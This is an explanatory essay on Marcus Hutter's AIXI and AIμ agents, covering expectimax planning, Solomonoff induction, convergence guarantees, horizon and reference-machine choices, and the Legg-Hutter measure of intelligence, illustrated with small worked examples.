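# AIXI and complete knowledge: is general intelligence an optimisation problem?

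## What does it mean to know the environment completely?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, one that acts in an unknown world to maximise its expected reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000, at first under the name AIξ, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and has since developed it in papers and two books. No program can carry out the calculation that defines AIXI, so its use is theoretical. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter, treat it as an upper limit for machine intelligence, though they admit a significant gap between the theory and current AI practice.

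The theory rests on the view that general intelligence is an optimisation problem. Hutter lists creativity, pattern recognition, learning, deduction, language, survival and other aspects of intelligence, and holds that most of them, if not all, amount to maximising some utility function, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. An optimisation problem consists of a set of options, a quantity that ranks them, and the task of finding the option that ranks highest. For a courier with ten parcels to deliver to ten addresses, the options are the orders in which she can visit them, distance ranks those orders, and the shortest route is the solution. Such a problem can be easy to state but hard to solve, since ten addresses already allow 3,628,800 orders and twenty allow more than two million million million.

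An agent chooses among ways of behaving and ranks them by the reward they bring. That reward depends on how the world responds, so Hutter builds his theory in two steps. The first describes AIμ, an agent that knows how its world responds and so needs only calculation to act well. The second describes AIXI, which is the same agent without that knowledge. AIXI therefore does not presuppose complete knowledge of its environment, although anyone who mistakes the first step for the whole theory will conclude that it does. The claim that it does is more defensible in looser senses of "complete knowledge", and telling these senses apart requires understanding how AIμ works.

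### Agent, environment and reward

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) starts with an agent and an environment that take turns. In each cycle, the agent performs an action and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a single number. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Since nothing else about the agent affects what happens, the theory can treat the agent and its policy as the same thing.

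Hutter models the agent and the environment as Turing machines, which are abstract computers. The agent writes its actions on one tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on another, which the agent reads. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read, so the agent can learn what happens inside the environment only through percepts. The arrangement is symmetrical except that the agent has to maximise reward and the environment does not. Hutter includes this asymmetry for a practical reason, because humans will eventually be the environment with which such an agent communicates, and they will want to dictate to it what is good and what is wrong, not the reverse.

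The same cycle is the standard framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn from rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, adds the rule that whatever the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore part of its environment. So is the computation of the reward, even if it takes place inside the robot's body, because an agent that could set its own reward would have no task left. The agent's control ends at this boundary, but its knowledge may extend well beyond it.

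Rewards can encode different tasks. A chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, and a robot in a maze might receive −1 for every step until it gets out, which encourages it to escape quickly. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding intermediate goals. A chess program that earned points for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

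### A known deterministic environment

Hutter begins with the easiest case. Suppose the environment is a fixed function, q, so that the same actions always bring the same percepts, and suppose the agent knows q. A policy p and the environment q then produce exactly one sequence of actions and percepts between them. Let the agent live for m cycles. The value of p in q is the sum of the rewards in that sequence:

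$$V^{pq}=r_1+r_2+\cdots+r_m$$

and the best policy is the one for which this sum is largest. All the parts of an optimisation problem are in place. If the agent has finitely many actions and m is finite, there are finitely many ways to behave, and a computer can find the best by going through them all. With two actions and three cycles there are eight sequences to compare. With a hundred cycles there are about 10³⁰, which no machine will ever get through, but the procedure is the same.

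Hutter restricts the agent's lifespan, m, because an infinite sum of rewards may not converge, not merely to keep the problem computable. For instance, two policies might both earn infinite reward, and the sum could not then rank them.

Hutter then writes that it is no surprise he could define and compute the best policy so easily, since the unrealistic assumption of a completely known deterministic environment "has trivialized everything". An agent with this knowledge has no reason to explore, since it could work out in advance whatever it might discover. It also doesn't need to weigh evidence or even look at its percepts, because it can calculate all of them before the first cycle and write down its whole list of actions. Of all the abilities people call intelligence, it needs only search. Hutter's remark is about how much of the usual difficulty of acting well the assumption removes, though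 it is easy to misread as a description of his theory, which he had hardly begun at that point.

### Known probabilities: the agent AIμ

Hutter next weakens the assumption by replacing the fixed function q with a probability distribution, μ, which gives the probability of each percept after any history and any action. He allows μ to describe either an environment that behaves randomly, as a die does, or one that follows a fixed rule about which the agent has only probabilistic information. For AIμ he assumes that the agent knows μ and that μ describes the environment's true behaviour.

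A policy no longer leads to a single sum of rewards, so the agent must rank policies by expectation, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A ticket that pays 10 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing has an expectation of 2. The value of a policy in μ is the expected sum of its future rewards, and AIμ is the policy with the highest value. John Aslanides calls AIμ the informed agent in *AIXIjs*, a website that demonstrates agents of this family.

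Hutter also writes the definition out as a rule for choosing each action. In cycle k, with the history h behind it, AIμ chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\;\mu(e_k\ldots e_m\mid h,\,a_k\ldots a_m)$$

where a stands for an action, e for a percept, r for the reward in that percept, and m for the last cycle that the agent takes into account. The formula is best read from the right. The term with μ is the probability that the environment will answer with a particular series of percepts if the agent performs a particular series of actions. In front of it stands the total reward that this series of percepts would contain. The sum over the last percept averages that total over everything the environment might do in the final cycle, and the maximum over the last action picks the action with the best average. With the final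 cycle settled in this way for every history that could lead up to it, the same pair of operations settles the cycle before, and so on back to the present. The "arg max" at the front differs from the other maxima only in its result, which is the best action itself and not the value that the action brings.

The maxima and sums must alternate in the order of time, so that each action can depend on every earlier percept and on no later one. Suppose an agent must call a fair coin before the toss and receives 1 for a correct call. If the formula puts the maximum over calls to the left of the average over tosses, it gives the correct value of 1/2. If the order is reversed, it picks the best call for each toss separately and gives a value of 1, as if the agent could see the future. An agent that fixed all its actions at the outset would make the opposite error of ignoring what it could learn along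 the way.

Computer scientists call this calculation expectimax. It generalises minimax, the classic procedure for games such as chess, in which a player assumes that the opponent will always make the most damaging reply. Hutter showed in his first paper that when the environment is a minimax player, AIμ becomes one too.

### An example with two buttons

A machine has two buttons. Pressing A gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. Pressing B gives no reward, but every later press of A is then certain to give 1. The agent knows all this and has three presses.

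Pressing A three times is worth 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5. Pressing B and then A twice is worth 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, which is more than any other policy achieves. AIμ finds this policy by working backwards from the last press. With one press left and B not yet pressed, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0. With two presses left, A brings 0.5 now and 0.5 later, while B brings 0 now and 1 later, so the two are equally good. With three presses left, B is better. The values below assume that the agent acts as well as possible after the first press.

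| Presses left | Value if the first press is A | Value if the first press is B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3 |

The machine and the agent's knowledge of it are the same in every row, but the horizon, the number of cycles over which the agent counts rewards, changes. An agent that looked only one cycle ahead would always press A, however well it understood what B does. Hutter gives chess as an example. If the only reward comes at the end of a won game, an agent that maximises just the next reward will play very badly. A finer reward, such as a count of the pieces on the board, would not fix this, because the agent's horizon has to exceed the length of a typical game.

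Complete knowledge of the environment does not by itself determine the best action. Someone must also choose a horizon, or a discounting scheme that gives later rewards less weight. Genewein and colleagues observe that the trade-off between near and distant rewards has no uniquely correct solution for a task without a natural end.

A small change to the machine shows what AIμ can still learn. Suppose a coin toss before the first cycle decides whether button A works. If it works, every press gives a reward of 1; if it does not, A gives no reward until the agent has pressed B. The first press of A still has a 1/2 probability of giving a reward, and pressing A throughout still has an expected reward of 1.5, but the agent can now find out from its first press which machine it has. If A gives a reward, the agent keeps pressing A and ends with 3. If not, it presses B and then A, and ends with 1.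 The average is 2, as good as beginning with B. The extra 0.5 comes from the maximum inside the sum, because the agent chooses its second action after seeing the first percept.

This agent learns something in the ordinary sense, although it has known the true probabilities from the start. The formula is the same whether those probabilities come from randomness in the machine or from the agent's ignorance of how the coin fell, so Hutter can later keep the formula and replace only μ.

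### What "formally solved" leaves unsolved

Hutter claims that every AI problem fits this form, and that the problem of maximising utility is therefore formally solved if the agent knows μ. He writes that this is neither remarkable nor new, since it is the essence of sequential decision theory, the established mathematics of choosing several actions in a row. In a footnote, he explains that a problem is formally solved when its solution has been rigorously and uniquely defined. The courier's problem is formally solved in this sense once somebody has written down the distances. Hutter identifies two remaining problems, the unknown μ and the amount of computation.

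Computation is a serious problem even for an agent that knows everything about its world. If μ is computable and the actions, percepts and horizon are all finite, a program could in principle work out AIμ's choices, which is not true of AIXI. But Aslanides calls AIμ infeasible in practice, and the sizes Hutter has in mind for a universal agent show why. He imagines an agent with a video camera for input and a screen for output, which exchanges roughly 2¹⁶ bits with its environment in each cycle and lives for about 2³² cycles. There are then 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible exchanges in a single cycle, so the agent will meet only a tiny fraction of them and hardly ever the same one twice.

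Exact solutions are out of reach even for much smaller problems. Sutton and Barto name three conditions for computing the best policy exactly: accurate knowledge of how the environment works, enough computing power, and the Markov property, which means that the present state contains everything in the past that matters for the future. Backgammon meets the first and third conditions, but it has about 10²⁰ states, and solving it exactly would have taken thousands of years on the computers available when they were writing. Similarly, a person may understand a Rubik's cube perfectly and still be unable to solve it. AIμ does not need the Markov property, because it conditions on the entire history rather than a summary of it. As a result, no situation ever recurs, so the agent cannot reuse what it worked out before.

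None of this changes the definition, but it does mean that "only a matter of calculation" describes the kind of problem AIμ faces, and that knowing the environment is different from being able to use that knowledge.

### Chess and driving

Hutter first observes that the problem of artificial intelligence would remain even with unlimited computation. Playing chess optimally would become trivial, but driving a car or surviving in nature would not.

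The rules of chess specify the legal moves in every position, the effect of each move on the board, and who has won. Aslanides notes that, with unlimited computing power, a program can follow every line of play to the end and choose its moves by minimax. But the opponent is also part of the environment, so the rules alone do not fully specify μ. Minimax fills the gap by assuming a perfect opponent, which secures the best result a player can guarantee. An agent that also knew the habits of a particular, fallible opponent could do better by setting traps that this opponent tends to fall into.

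Driving lacks what the rules supply in chess. Even the set of possible actions is unsettled. Sutton and Barto ask in an exercise whether the driver's actions are movements of the pedals and wheel, the torque on the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. The utility function would have to combine arriving soon, arriving safely and the convenience of everybody else on the road, and nobody has specified how much each should count. Above all, no one can write down μ, the probabilities with which ice, children and other drivers will respond to each turn of the wheel. Hutter says that, except in special cases, we know neither the utility function nor the environment in advance.

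The contrast is therefore mainly about whether the problem is well defined, not how difficult it is. Chess is hard but well defined, while most adults can drive even though nobody has yet fully defined driving as a problem. More computing power helps only once that has been done. If we had a complete μ for the road, a reward and a horizon, driving would be trivial in the same sense as chess. Hutter concludes that the AI problem as a whole had not been well defined, and he offers AIXI as a candidate for the missing definition. AIXI would deal with the unknown environment, but the reward would still have to be supplied.

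### Strict and weaker senses of complete knowledge

In the strict sense, an agent knows its environment completely when it has μ, the true rule or probabilities governing the environment's response to every action after every history. Sutton and Barto use "problems of complete knowledge" in this sense, for problems where the agent has a complete and accurate model of how the environment works. AIμ meets this condition by definition.

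AIXI does not know its environment completely. The true environment, μ, appears nowhere in its formula, and Hutter has consistently described the agent this way. His first book on the theory, *Universal artificial intelligence*, presents decision theory as suited to active agents in known environments and sets out to combine it with a theory of prediction for unknown ones. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) places AIXI in an "arbitrary computable but unknown environment". *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), also concerns what it means to act intelligently in an unknown environment. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI does not know the reward function either, and has to infer from the rewards it receives what brings more.

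One can also overstate AIXI's ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* says AIXI starts "without any knowledge of the environment it lives in", but a few lines later it gives the agent prior probabilities that favour simple environments. Although it does not know μ, the agent begins with expectations about which environments are likely. Hutter says more precisely that AIXI assumes only that a computable distribution generates the environment's responses.

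People might also use complete knowledge in a weaker sense, such as a full view of the environment's present condition, which neither agent has. Alex's Notes, a reader's summary of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, uses games to show how this differs from knowing the rules. In solitaire, a player can know all the rules while most of the cards lie face down. In a new computer game, a player may see the whole map without knowing what the buttons do. Complete knowledge in the strict sense is what the solitaire player has. AIμ would know the odds of every card, but it would have to turn the cards over to see them.

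Complete knowledge can also mean certainty that the true environment is somewhere on the agent's list of hypotheses, even if the agent doesn't know which one is true. AIXI does assume this condition, called realisability, but it is a much weaker assumption than knowledge of μ.

*Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), an essay by Weinbaum and Veitas, criticises the whole framework. It objects that models like AIXI take the environment as given in advance and independent of any observer, separate the agent sharply from it, and give the agent a clearly defined goal. The agent–environment cycle itself presupposes all this, so the objection applies equally to AIμ and AIXI, and would still apply if μ were replaced by anything else. Weinbaum and Veitas also hold that the agent cannot change the environment and can only discover its behaviour and respond. This is true of the environment's rule but not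 of its condition. In the two-button example, pressing B changes what the machine will do from then on, but μ already specified that effect. It would also have specified the effect of taking the machine apart, had the agent been able to do so. The model could be called complete in the sense that its definition fixes every possibility before the first cycle, but this gives the agent no information about the rule it faces.

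AIμ is useful even where nobody has its knowledge, because it shows how much there was to gain. On the first button machine, it expects 2 from three presses. An agent that presses at random can expect about 1.06, and any agent that has to find out for itself what B does can at best match AIμ. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter uses AIμ, the optimal informed decision maker, as a benchmark of this kind. AIXI replaces μ in the formula with ξ, a weighted mixture of all computable environments, and Hutter asks in which senses such a learner comes to match AIμ.

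## How does AIXI act when it does not know its environment?

An agent that does not know μ still needs probabilities for the results of its actions, or it cannot calculate an expected reward to maximise. Hutter takes them from a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, published in 1964. The method considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives short programs more weight than long ones. It only predicts, so Hutter had to extend it to an agent that acts.

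Hutter's 2000 paper contains the whole construction, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* refers readers to his 2005 book for the formal definitions and results.

### Programs as hypotheses

In this theory, a hypothesis about the world is a computer program. An environment is computable if some program can calculate its responses or, where chance plays a part, their probabilities to any desired precision. A thermostat, a chess program and a fair die are all computable. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, Leike (2016) writes that the current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and that no evidence suggests the physical universe is uncomputable.

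The programs run on a universal Turing machine, called the reference machine, which can imitate every other Turing machine if given the right program. For most purposes one can think of it as a programming language. Its programs are strings of bits, so each has a definite length.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces the object on the reference machine. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short program with a loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the record can produce it. Most strings are similarly hard to compress. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits but at most 1,023 programs shorter than ten bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of these strings can have a complexity below ten.

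The complexity of an environment μ, written K(μ), is the length of the shortest program that calculates the probabilities in μ. It can be small even if everything the agent observes is complex. Hutter imagines a noisy world in which the agent's camera images contain much incompressible detail, but the rules that generate them are simple. The length of the rules, rather than the complexity of the images, will matter for learning.

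The length of an object's shortest program differs from one machine to another, but only within limits. Suppose the shortest program for some object is 500 bits long on one machine. A second machine can run the same program with an interpreter, just as a computer can run software written for an old games console. If the interpreter is 2,000 bits long, the object's complexity on the second machine is at most 2,500 bits. This 2,000-bit limit on the increase is the same for every object, however complex. This result, the invariance theorem, is why Hutter can speak of complexity without naming a machine each time.

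### Solomonoff's method of prediction

Suppose that the data are a sequence of bits, x, and the task is to predict the next one. Solomonoff's method keeps every program whose output begins with x and gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2 to the power −ℓ. A program of three bits has weight 1/8 and one of ten bits has weight 1/1,024. These are also the probabilities of hitting on each program by tossing a fair coin for every bit. The total weight of the programs that fit is therefore the probability that the reference machine, fed with coin tosses, would print the data:

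$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the reference machine, and the sum runs over the programs p whose output starts with x. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the weight of the programs that continue x with 1, divided by the weight of all the programs in the sum.

Suppose the data are 1111 and only two programs fit. A three-bit program prints ones forever, and a six-bit program prints four ones followed by zeros. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/64, so the next bit is 1 with probability 8/9. That bit will rule out one of the programs.

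Hutter sees two old principles in Solomonoff's method. One is Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the facts. The other, which goes back to Epicurus, is to keep every explanation that fits. Solomonoff's method keeps them all and gives simpler ones more weight. Bayesian statistics had left open which probabilities to start with, because Bayes's rule only specifies how to revise them in the light of evidence. The weights 2 to the power −ℓ provide a starting point for every computable hypothesis, which is why they are called the universal prior.

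These programs are all deterministic, but the method can still handle random events. For every possible series of coin tosses, there is a program that contains the series as a list. Each new toss rules out programs with about half the remaining weight, and the rest are again about evenly divided over the next toss, so the predicted probability stays close to 1/2. ξ can also be defined directly as a mixture of probabilistic environments, each with a weight of about 2 to the power −K. Leike cites a proof by Wood and colleagues that the two definitions are equivalent.

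### How many mistakes the method makes

The guarantee is easiest to see for a sequence without randomness. Suppose a program of ℓ bits generates the sequence, and the predictor always predicts the bit backed by programs with more total weight. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because the programs that predicted the wrong bit had at least as much weight as those that predicted the right one. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2 to the power −ℓ, because the program that generates the sequence has that weight and is never eliminated. The weight can therefore halve at most ℓ times, so a predictor facing an endless sequence from a 1,000-bit program makes at most 1,000 mistakes.

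For sequences that involve chance, Solomonoff proved a similar bound in 1978. Let μₜ be the true probability that the bit at step t is 0, given the earlier bits, and let ξₜ be the probability that the method assigns to it. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathrm{E}\left[(\xi_t-\mu_t)^2\right]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)+c$$

where E is the expectation under μ and c is a constant that does not depend on μ. The left side adds up the squared errors over infinitely many steps, yet the right side is finite for every computable μ. The errors must therefore shrink towards zero. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits and c is negligible, the right side is about 347. An error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so on average there can be no more than about 35,000 steps with an error of that size, however long the sequence runs.

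The predictor uses neither μ nor K(μ), which appear only in the proof. A second bound limits how many more mistakes it makes than a predictor that knows μ, which still makes some because the sequence is partly random. In Leike's version, if K(μ) is 1,000 and the informed predictor has made a million mistakes, Solomonoff's method has made at most about 76,000 more on average. This surplus grows no faster than the square root of the informed predictor's mistakes, so it shrinks relative to them as they accumulate.

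Changing the reference machine changes K(μ) by at most the length of an interpreter, so the bounds hold on every machine, with a different constant. In the deterministic case, an interpreter of 2,000 bits can add at most 2,000 mistakes. Leike points out that the constant may be large enough to rule out any machine-independent guarantee for a finite time. In the long run, however, the method succeeds even with a terrible reference machine.

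The method makes few mistakes, but it becomes certain slowly. Even on a computable sequence, the probability it gives to the correct next bit approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. Suppose the sequence is all ones. A program that prints ones up to step one billion and zeros afterwards is short, because "one billion" is easy to describe, and it keeps its weight until that step arrives. Other short programs switch to zeros at later round numbers, so some always remain to be ruled out.

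### From prediction to action

Solomonoff's programs print the same sequence whatever the predictor does. An agent's percepts depend on its actions, so Hutter lets the programs read the actions. A program q now receives the agent's actions one after another and prints a percept in reply to each. It has to print every percept before it reads the next action, which prevents the present from depending on choices the agent has yet to make. The mixture of all such programs is

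$$\xi(e_1\ldots e_k\mid a_1\ldots a_k)=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_k)=e_1\ldots e_k}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The actions are to the right of the bar because they are given. AIXI assigns probabilities to how the world will respond to an action, not to the action itself.

All that remains is to put ξ where μ stood in the formula for AIμ. In cycle k, AIXI chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

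This complete definition is easiest to read from the inside out, starting with the condition under the last sum. Each imagined course of events consists of everything that has happened up to cycle k and one possible continuation up to cycle m. The condition selects every program that, when run on the actions in that course, prints exactly the percepts in it. The sum of these programs' weights measures how plausible the continuation is. The formula multiplies this sum by the total reward the continuation would bring. The remaining sums and maxima work as they do for AIμ.

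AIμ's formula contained a conditional probability. In AIXI, this would require dividing by the total weight of all programs that fit the past. Hutter leaves out this division, which would scale the value of every available action by the same factor and so would not change which action is best.

AIXI learns by excluding the programs that its history contradicts. The condition on q does this without a separate learning procedure in the formula. A program counts only if it reproduces all the percepts, including those the agent has already received. If it would have printed a different percept at any point in the past, it fails the condition for every imagined future and never counts again.

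This agrees with the usual Bayesian rule. In Aslanides's account, the reasoner multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave the latest percept, then divides by the probability the mixture gave it. An environment that gave the percept a probability of 0.9 therefore triples in weight relative to one that gave it 0.3. A deterministic program gives every percept a probability of either 1 or 0, so its weight either falls to zero or grows by the same factor as the weight of every other program that predicted the percept. If two programs both fit everything AIXI has observed, the ratio of their weights stays the same, even after a million cycles. AIXI can distinguish them only by observing a percept that they predict differently.

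As with AIμ, each later action in AIXI's plan may depend on percepts that have not yet arrived. Those percepts will also rule out programs that don't match them, so AIXI evaluates an action by both the reward it is likely to bring and the better choices that the resulting information would allow. AIXI will sometimes accept a lower reward now to learn something, even without a rule telling it to explore.

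### An example with two levers

A machine has two levers, and the agent pulls one in each cycle. For simplicity, suppose only two programs are possible. The shorter program is two bits long, and under it the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5 and the right lever always gives nothing. The longer program is three bits long, and under it the left lever also gives 0.5 but the right lever gives 1. The programs' weights are 1/4 and 1/8. Dividing each weight by their total gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

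The agent has m pulls. If it only ever pulls the left lever, it receives m/2, whichever program is true. If it tries the right lever first, a single pull settles the matter. With probability 1/3 the lever pays 1, and the agent stays with it and ends with m. With probability 2/3 the lever pays nothing, and the agent moves to the left lever for the remaining m − 1 pulls. The expected total is

$$\frac13\,m+\frac23\cdot\frac{m-1}{2}=\frac{2m}{3}-\frac13$$

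This exceeds m/2 when m is greater than 2. Pulling the left lever first would gain nothing, because it gives the same reward under both programs and reveals nothing about which one is correct. AIXI, limited to these two programs, therefore begins with the right lever whenever it has at least three pulls.

The table compares both policies with what an agent could expect on average if somebody told it beforehand which program was true.

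| Pulls (m) | Left lever only | Right lever first | Average if told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 6.67 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 66.33 | 66.67 |

With ten pulls, AIXI expects a total reward of 6.33 and an informed agent expects 6.67, so not knowing the environment lowers the expected total reward by 1/3. The difference is the same with a hundred pulls, because AIXI wastes only one pull, worth 0.5, if the right-hand lever turns out to be worthless, which has a probability of 2/3. Leike proves that, in general, the best value an agent can expect under a mixture is never higher than the average of the best values it could reach in each environment separately.

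Both figures are averages over the agent's own probabilities, and the actual result depends on which program is true. If the longer program is true, AIXI makes the same ten pulls as AIμ and receives 10. If the shorter program is true, AIXI receives 4.5, while AIμ receives 5 because it knows the environment and avoids the right lever.

Aslanides describes a simpler agent that always adopts the simplest program not yet refuted and acts as if it were true. In this example, that agent would adopt the two-bit program and pull the left lever. The reward of 0.5 would match the program's prediction every time, so the agent would never have a reason to abandon the program, even if the right lever gave twice the reward. AIXI keeps both programs, and it tries the right lever because the less likely one still has a third of the weight.

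The full AIXI would also have to consider infinitely many longer programs. In some, the right lever pays only from the tenth pull onwards, and in others it breaks the machine. A single pull would exclude many of these programs, and most of the rest would have little weight.

### What AIXI is certain to learn

Solomonoff's convergence result partly carries over to agents. Hutter shows that in any computable environment, the probabilities ξ assigns to the next percepts converge with probability 1 to the true ones as the history grows. The proof is essentially the one for passive prediction, and it holds however the agent chooses its actions.

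Leike states a corresponding result for values. Let π be any policy and h the history that it produces in the true environment. Then, again with probability 1,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h)\;\to\;0$$

The first term is the future reward that the agent expects from its policy according to ξ, and the second is the policy's true value. An agent that follows π thus eventually estimates correctly how well it will do if it keeps following π. This property is called on-policy convergence, and AIXI has it in every computable environment.

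The result does not extend to actions that the agent never takes. In the two-lever example, suppose the three-bit program is true but the agent looks only one pull ahead. It pulls the left lever, because that gives a certain reward of 0.5 while the right lever's expected reward is 1/3. It learns nothing from this, so it faces the same choice with the same probabilities in the next cycle. After a million cycles, it predicts the left lever's rewards perfectly and knows exactly what its policy is worth, but it still expects a reward of 1/3 from the right lever, whose true reward is 1.

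Hutter found that good predictions along the agent's path would bring good predictions everywhere if the prediction error for every alternative action never exceeded some fixed multiple of the error for the action taken. He calls environments that meet this condition uniform. He showed that in uniform environments with a bounded horizon, the share of AIXI's choices that are seriously worse than AIμ's tends to zero. He concedes that some relevant environments are not uniform. The two levers are an example. For the agent that always pulls left, the error is 0 on the left and 2/3 on the right, and no multiple of 0 is as large as 2/3.

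The table shows that a longer horizon would have fixed this agent's problem. But AIXI does not always explore enough. Aslanides notes that learning the value of one's own policy is different from finding the best policy.

Even when AIXI has only to predict, its guarantees are weaker than those for Solomonoff's method. Suppose each action is a guess at the next bit of a computable sequence, a correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the agent looks one cycle ahead. Solomonoff's method makes at most about K mistakes, where K is the complexity of the sequence. For AIXI, Hutter could prove only a bound of about 2 to the power K. If K is 20 bits, AIXI's bound is roughly a million mistakes, compared with about 20 for Solomonoff's method.

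The gap arises because AIXI's programs print rewards rather than bits. In Solomonoff's method, every program predicts one bit or the other, so a wrong prediction removes at least half the weight. A program that prints rewards may reward both guesses or neither. AIXI's preferred guess may therefore have little weight behind it, and a mistake removes only that weight. This weight is at least that of the correct guess, about 2^−K, which limits the mistakes to about 2^K. Hutter strongly suspects that the true figure is much closer to K, but he offers only weak arguments and says he could not construct a sequence on which AIXI does worse.

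### What remains fixed before the first cycle

Hutter calls AIXI a theory without adjustable parameters. AIXI has to learn even the rules of chess from the replies and rewards it receives. It still assumes realisability, meaning that the true environment is in the mixture ξ, but ξ contains every computable environment, so the environment only has to be computable. Prediction can still work when this assumption fails. A coin whose bias is an incomputable number lies outside the mixture, but Leike shows that Solomonoff's method still predicts its tosses well, because the mixture contains coins with biases arbitrarily close to that number.

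Someone must also choose the sets of possible actions and percepts, the reference machine and the lifetime m before AIXI can begin. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* holds that any reasonable choice of these will do. The sets of actions and percepts must be finite, so that a best action always exists. AIXI cannot discover a new kind of action during its life, although it can find new uses for the ones it has. Hutter does not expect the choice of sets to introduce bias as long as they are simple, for example all strings of 2¹⁶ bits.

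The formula also treats the reward differently from the rest of the percept. AIXI has to learn what brings reward, but not which of its inputs is the reward or that it should seek more of it. The theory does not specify where the reward signal comes from, and Leike remarks that its origin does not concern him.

Hutter regards the horizon as the only significantly arbitrary element in AIXI. A fixed lifetime is a natural choice if the lifetime is known, but it seldom is. Discounting future rewards by a constant factor per cycle replaces the lifetime with another time scale that also needs justification. He also considers a horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age, and observes that people of age k seldom plan more than about k years ahead.

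An infinite horizon would remove the need to choose a horizon, but it can lead to absurd behaviour. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent that works for k days in a row may then take k² days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With a longer lifetime, the agent should work longer first. An agent with no last day can always improve its plan by postponing the holiday, so it works for ever and receives no reward. AIμ would make the same mistake even with complete knowledge of the rule, so the problem comes from the infinite horizon rather than from ignorance of the environment. Hutter was unsure whether the choice of horizon matters little once the horizon is long enough or will prove to be a central problem for any planning system.

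He was less concerned about the choice of reference machine, because he thought AIXI depends on it only slightly. The bounds support this view for prediction, since a poor machine causes only a limited number of mistakes before the data correct the predictions. But an agent's data depend on its actions, and a poor machine can keep it from taking the actions that would produce the correcting data. Suppose that, on a different reference machine, the program in which the right lever gives a reward of 1 takes twelve bits, while the other program still takes two. The probability that the right lever is the better one is then 1/1,025 instead of 1/3. By the same calculation as before, AIXI tries the right lever only if it has more than 1,024 pulls. Otherwise it pulls the left lever every time and never receives a percept that counts against that choice.

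## Is AIXI the most intelligent agent possible?

Hutter has argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Testing this claim requires a way to compare agents. Hutter and Shane Legg proposed a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), and AIXI gets the highest possible score on it. But the score depends on the reference machine, and in 2015 Hutter helped prove that a different machine can put AIXI near the bottom of the scale.

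### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter compared definitions of intelligence from psychology and AI research and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The range matters to them because it separates people from specialised machines. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

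The formal version covers every computable environment. It needs no separate list of goals, because each environment gives out rewards and thereby sets a goal. Legg and Hutter also require that the total reward in an environment never exceed 1. This keeps all values finite and spares them the choice of a horizon, because each environment then settles for itself how much of its reward comes early and how much comes late. The intelligence of a policy π is

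$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where V is the value of π in the environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter use the weights of the universal prior, and they observe that intelligence tests reward the same preference for simplicity. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58.

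They accept that an intelligent choice can turn out badly. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player gets the note for answering yes and loses it for answering no. By the thirteenth note, yes is clearly the intelligent answer, even if the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes in that round. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive.

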